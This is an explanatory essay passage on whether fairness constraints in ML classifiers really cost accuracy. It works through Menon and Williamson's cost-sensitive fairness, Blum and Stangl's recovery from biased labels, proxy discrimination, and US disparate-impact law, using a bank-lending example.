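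Arrest records are a clearer case. Cofone (2025), an Oxford law professor, points out in the draft *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI* that courts want to know who will commit a crime, but their risk models predict who will be arrested. Some criminologists cited in the draft estimate that Black suspects are more than twice as likely as white suspects to be arrested. Others put the gap in the probability of arrest between 9% and 22%. A model could therefore predict arrests perfectly and still overstate the risk that Black defendants pose, and more arrest data would not correct this.

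Cofone also concedes that a fairness adjustment may correct too little or too much, depending on how its size compares with the bias. The weight that equalises lending rates would cancel the recording error only by chance. In the table, if staff misfiled 5% of the repayments, full parity overcorrects and adds about six mistakes.

Two experiments compare accuracy on biased and unbiased labels. According to *How to be fair?* (2024), Wick and colleagues' *Unlocking fairness* (2019) added increasing amounts of bias to a dataset and scored the models on both the fair and the biased version. The results supported Wick and colleagues' claim that the trade-off is a false notion, but every fairness method except a semi-supervised one failed when the bias lay in who was in the data. *ABCFair* (2024) trained several fairness methods on the biased labels of a school performance dataset that also has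 unbiased labels. As the models became fairer, their accuracy fell on the biased labels but rose on the unbiased ones. The methods that had looked best on the biased labels did worse on the unbiased ones. Because this is only one dataset, it shows that the reversal can happen in practice but not how often.

### Recovering the best rule from biased records

A fairness requirement can sometimes undo such bias even if nobody knows how large it is. Blum and Stangl (2019) prove this for equality of opportunity in *Recovering from Biased Data*. In a simple case of their model, half of each group are good prospects, who repay 80% of the time, and the other half repay 20% of the time. Group 0 makes up a quarter of the population, and half of its repayers are wrongly recorded as defaulters. Its recorded repayment rates are therefore 40% and 10%, both below 50%, so a learner that minimises recorded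 error refuses the whole group.

If the learner must also satisfy equality of opportunity, measured on the same faulty records, it can refuse all of group 0 only by refusing all of group 1 too. Group 1 is three times as large and has correct labels, so refusing everyone gives a recorded error of 43.75%. Lending to the good prospects in both groups meets the requirement, because group 0's repayers are all equally likely to be misfiled and the rule therefore reaches 80% of the recorded repayers in each group. Its recorded error is 23.75%, so the learner picks this rule, which is also the best one on the true outcomes.

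If r is group 0's share of the population and e is the best rule's error rate, refusing everyone is the worse option whenever

(1 − r)(1 − 2e) + r[1 − 2e − 2ν(1 − e)] > 0

Here the left-hand side is 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.40. Blum and Stangl also allow some of group 0's repayers or defaulters to be missing from the data. When group 0 is at most a quarter of the population and e is below one third, recovery works for any amount of misfiling or missing data short of 100%.

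They say that demographic parity, Menon and Williamson's main notion of fairness, cannot do this. In their worked example, half of group 0's repayers are missing from the data and prospects are perfectly predictable. Good prospects then make up a third of the recorded group instead of half, so the best rule violates parity on the records. They only assert that demographic parity has similar limitations when outcomes are misfiled, and this is wrong because misfiling removes nobody from the data, so the best rule still accepts half of each group. Working through the recorded errors gives the same inequality as for equality of opportunity. In the misfiling example, lending to the good prospects has the lowest recorded error of any rule with equal acceptance rates.

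Equalised odds does fail here, because it rules out the best rule. That rule accepts 20% of the recorded defaulters in group 1 but 40% of those in group 0, many of whom actually repaid.

Another option is to count each of group 0's recorded repayers three times, which restores the group's recorded repayment rate to 50%. Blum and Stangl show that reweighting fails when two biases cancel out in the recorded rate. Suppose a quarter of each group would repay, but half of group 0's repayers are recorded as defaulters and two-thirds of its true defaulters are missing from the data. The group's recorded rate is still a quarter, so reweighting changes nothing and leaves those repayers mislabeled.

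All of this assumes that the two groups are equally creditworthy. In Blum and Stangl's model, the best rule accepts the same share of each group and makes errors at the same rate in both. They admit that this may not be realistic everywhere, but cite crimes that groups commit at similar rates even though police arrest them at very different rates. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to arbitrary populations, but still requires the best classifier to be fair as well as robust. The theorems therefore show how to recover the best classifier from biased records if that classifier is fair, but they don't prove that it is.

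The bank cannot tell from its own files whether the recorded repayment rates of 57% and 45.5% reflect accurate records of two different groups or 20% misfiling in one of two nearly identical groups. Blum and Stangl suggest estimating ν by comparing the groups' repayment rates, which assumes that the true rates are equal. A lender would need outside evidence, such as an audit of a sample of the loans recorded as defaults.

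### Is the trade-off in the data?

Menon and Williamson stress in a footnote that the trade-off they measure is inherent to the problem, not to the technique. But the problem consists of a recorded distribution, a set of features and a target cost, all of which somebody chose. In the table above, the applicants and the decisions stay the same while the effect of parity changes from 12 more mistakes to 15 fewer.

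Differences between groups in the data do not always create a trade-off, although critics are often told that they do. For a bank allowed to use any rule, demographic parity does not increase the cost-sensitive risk if equal shares of the two groups have a repayment chance above c, however much the groups differ otherwise. But parity can increase the risk even when both groups repay at the same rate. Suppose 60% of each group would repay and c is 0.7. The bank has detailed files on group 1 and can tell exactly who will repay, but it knows nothing about group 0, so everyone there has a 60% chance and gets no loan. Requiring parity would then increase the risk, even though the labels are correct and the groups are equally reliable.

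Better information on group 0 would remove this trade-off, and some researchers recommend collecting it. Cooper and Abrams object that this puts the burden on people who already face more surveillance than others, and that disclosure can harm some of them much more than others. They give the example of transgender people, who risk discrimination when they reveal their gender identity. They suggest asking how much surveillance is tolerable for a given gain in fairness, and whether a few good features would be enough.

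Cofone lists Menon and Williamson's 2018 paper among the academic sources of the claim that fairness costs accuracy. The paper does not claim this in general, since its frontier starts with a stretch of fairness that costs nothing. Cofone allows that a trade-off can be real, but only under three conditions:

- the definition of fairness does not itself involve accuracy
- the recorded outcome closely tracks what the decision-maker cares about
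- the recorded outcome is not biased

The last condition matches the calculations above, but the other two are doubtful. Cofone counts equality of opportunity and equalised odds as definitions that involve accuracy and infers that they cannot conflict with it, but error rates can be equal without being low. For instance, equality of opportunity raised the bank's risk in the population with savings records.

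The condition about tracking has a different problem, which is that random errors in the records can hide some of the mistakes parity adds. Suppose clerks randomly misfile 20% of all outcomes, in both groups and in both directions. At c = 0.5, this changes none of the bank's decisions if it has enough data. Parity appears to add 7.2 mistakes on the noisy records, but it still adds 12.

### The welfare of borrowers

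A loan can hurt the borrower, because a default can ruin their credit. Equal acceptance rates can therefore leave both groups worse off. Suppose two groups have 1,000 people each, with repayment chances spread evenly between 0.2 and 1 in group 1 and between 0 and 0.8 in group 0. At c = 0.5, the bank lends to 62.5% of group 1 and 37.5% of group 0. With c̄ = 0.5 and λ = 0.2, the thresholds become 0.6 for group 1 and 0.4 for group 0, and the bank lends to half of each group.

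This policy refuses 125 people in group 1, who had an average repayment chance of 55%, and accepts 125 people in group 0, whose average chance is 45%. If a default harms a borrower as much as a repaid loan helps one, each group loses the equivalent of the benefit from 12.5 repaid loans. Group 1 loses because the refused loans would have done more good than harm, and group 0 loses because its new loans do more harm than good.

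Group 0 gains only if a default does less than 82% as much harm as a repaid loan does good. At 50%, group 0 gains 21.9 and group 1 loses 40.6, and whether that is an improvement depends on how much more one cares about the worse-off group. Neither part of the combined risk measures these gains and losses. The target cost c describes the bank's losses, and the sensitive risk counts every loan to group 0 as an improvement, even if the borrower defaults. A regulator could choose c to include the harm to borrowers, but would have to estimate that harm first.

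A welfare economist would usually start from the other end, by predicting repayment as accurately as possible, using the group if it helps, and then deciding how much extra a loan to each group is worth. If a loan to group g has an extra social value of b, the bank should accept members of that group when η is above c − b. This partly supports Menon and Williamson, because their attribute-aware rule has the same form. Its extra values are

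group 0: λc̄

group 1: −λ(1 − c̄)

The negative value for group 1 is hard to defend on welfare grounds. It counts every loan to group 1 as a small harm, even when refusing the loan helps nobody in group 0, and this is why the bank levelled down. Setting c̄ to 1 removes the penalty. In the population with four repayment chances, the bank then reaches parity just above λ = 0.05 by lending to more people in group 0, and no value of λ makes it refuse loans to group 1 that it would otherwise make. But the sensitive risk no longer measures the gap between the groups, so the bank would overshoot parity at λ = 0.2 unless it also set a limit. When the number of loans is fixed, helping group 0 means refusing people in group 1 whatever c̄ is.

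Decisions based on accurate predictions and the right thresholds can still have bad long-term effects. Corbett-Davies and colleagues, who studied pretrial detention, assumed that policymakers want the rule with the highest immediate utility among those that meet a fairness standard. Cooper and Abrams reply that policymakers take a longer view. Detaining someone may make a later arrest more likely, and repaying a loan may make the next one easier to get. Such effects could strengthen or weaken the case for parity, and a formula that scores one round of decisions omits them.

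Cooper and Abrams also object to treating fairness as strict equality, since remedying past discrimination may require favouring a group for a while. The combined risk can represent such a policy, because a large enough weight gives group 0 the higher acceptance rate. However, Menon and Williamson's symmetrised measure counts this difference as unfair.

### Judging people by proxies

A lender that is not allowed to use an applicant's group in its decisions has to rely on the applicant's other information. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, argue that relying on this information can lead to members of the same group being treated differently for irrelevant reasons. They study methods that use the group in training but not in decisions. Menon and Williamson's attribute-blind rule is one such method.

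They simulated a company that hires on experience alone. Men average 11 years of experience and women 5, and women tend to have longer hair. (The printed formula contradicts this description by giving the long-haired group more experience.) An ordinary classifier predicted the company's decisions with 96% accuracy and hired women at 26% of the rate for men. They then trained Zafar and colleagues' covariance method, which raised the ratio to 105% by rewarding long hair and lowered accuracy to 74%. It no longer hired several women with more than 12 years of experience because their hair was short, but it did hire some long-haired men with little experience.

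Most of the lost accuracy comes from parity itself. In the population that Lipton and colleagues describe, separate thresholds for men and women would give equal hiring rates at an accuracy of about 80%, so parity accounts for about 16 of the 22 lost percentage points. The other six or so come from the ban on using sex and the covariance method's straight boundary. The harm to short-haired women, however, is entirely due to the proxy.

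Menon and Williamson's attribute-blind rule has the same side effect. If λ = 0.2, two women might have a 70% and a 60% chance of doing well in the job, and files that suggest an 80% and a 20% chance, respectively, of being male. Leaving out constants, their scores are 0.70 − 0.16 = 0.54 and 0.60 − 0.04 = 0.56, so the less qualified woman ranks higher. This never happens under an attribute-aware rule, because everyone in a group faces the same threshold. With a positive λ, the bank also refuses some people in group 0 whom it would have accepted before if it uses the attribute-blind rule, but none if it uses the attribute-aware one.

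Lipton and colleagues prove that a rule with separate thresholds for each group is at least as accurate as any rule that ignores the group but matches its acceptance rate in each group. In the population with savings records, exact parity reduced accuracy more than seven times as much when using the group was banned.

They also identify a perverse incentive. An employer that must ignore sex gets a better trade-off by collecting data, such as hair length, that predict sex but are irrelevant to the job. In Menon and Williamson's terms, such data make η̄ more accurate and bring the attribute-blind frontier closer to the attribute-aware one. If the files reveal everyone's sex, the two frontiers coincide, and the blind rule in effect sets a separate threshold for each sex.

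The best defence of the attribute-blind formula is that this problem comes from the ban on using the group. The formula gives the lowest combined risk possible under that ban, and any method that pursues parity under it must find differences between the groups somewhere in the files. Because the objection is to the ban, it matters what the law requires.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

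American discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means intentionally treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, including through a proxy chosen for that purpose. Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that harms one group more than another without sufficient justification.

Group thresholds are clearly open to a disparate-treatment claim. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cutoff scores on employment tests according to race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, which is almost exactly what the attribute-aware rule does. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating on grounds including race and sex. An American company would therefore take a serious legal risk by using the attribute-aware rule, which Lipton and colleagues prove to be the most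 accurate.

The attribute-blind rule may not be legally safe either. Lipton and colleagues argue that a rule that reconstructs the group from other data should be no less suspect than one that uses it openly. But they also say that methods of this type fit the Supreme Court's decision in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) quite well. New Haven had thrown out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because too few Black candidates had passed, and the Court ruled against the city. The decision leaves more room for designing a fair test in advance than for changing the results afterwards. Setting λ before anyone applies looks more like designing a test in advance, though the rule still sets a higher threshold for applicants who seem to belong to group 1. Lipton and colleagues say the legal status of different treatment by an algorithm is debated.

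The frontier could serve as evidence in disparate-impact cases. A company can defend a practice as a business necessity, but it may still lose if a less discriminatory alternative would have served it as well. Cofone notes that courts and agencies have required such alternatives to be equally or comparably effective, so the size of the trade-off can decide a case. In the two groups of 1,000, closing the whole gap in acceptance rates adds 1.25 percentage points of error, but closing half of it adds only 0.31, because the first decisions to change are those about people closest to the threshold, about whom the bank is nearly indifferent. A plaintiff could argue that a rule that halves the gap is comparably effective.

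Many models can have nearly the same accuracy but treat groups differently, a finding called model multiplicity. Cofone argues that a company that trained only one model therefore has not shown that its disparity was necessary. In Rodolfa and colleagues' public-policy projects, group thresholds hardly changed precision, which is consistent with this argument.

Federal enforcement of disparate impact has weakened since an executive order of 23 April 2025, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, made it a low priority for agencies. Workers can still sue, because Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991 and an executive order cannot repeal a statute. The order lowers a company's risk of a federal case over unequal outcomes but not its risk of a claim over group thresholds, so the company has less legal reason to choose a positive λ than it had in 2018.

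### Menon and Williamson's own reservations

Menon and Williamson anticipated part of the legal objection. In an appendix to the preprint, they use a standard definition of discrimination as treating people according to the group they seem to belong to instead of their individual merit, and they write that their notions of fairness "glaringly" fail this test. By that definition, they say, the only non-discriminatory approach is to ignore the protected characteristic and accept whatever outcome follows. They call this tension an unresolved challenge.

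The concession covers both versions of their rule, because the attribute-aware bank treats people differently based on their group and the attribute-blind bank does so based on a guess about their group. The appendix also includes a warning against drawing conclusions about individuals from their membership of a category, which the attribute-blind bank does.

They add that categories such as race are choices people make rather than features of the world, and that their boundaries can be ambiguous and contested. The formula takes Ȳ as given. If the bank defined the groups differently, η̄, the frontier and who gains or loses a loan would all change.

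The appendix compares two philosophers of justice, John Rawls and Amartya Sen. Rawls asked what rules people would choose if they did not know their own position in society. Menon and Williamson think the equivalent in machine learning is that group membership should neither improve nor worsen a person's outcome, a standard their own rule does not meet. They side with Sen, who held that identifying a perfectly just arrangement is neither necessary nor sufficient for making progress. They therefore measure the available trade-offs without recommending one, because they think a universally right choice is unlikely to exist.

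This only partly answers critics who accuse Menon and Williamson of putting accuracy first. Cooper and Abrams observe that researchers nearly always write about the cost of fairness when they could equally write about the cost of accuracy, and that this wording makes fairness the goal that needs justifying. The mathematics does not favour either description. At λ = 1/12, the bank can accept one more unit of target risk to gain 12 units of sensitive risk, or give up 12 units of sensitive risk to reduce target risk by one. But the frontier F is measured from the most accurate classifier, so the classifier with no fairness requirement has zero cost by definition.
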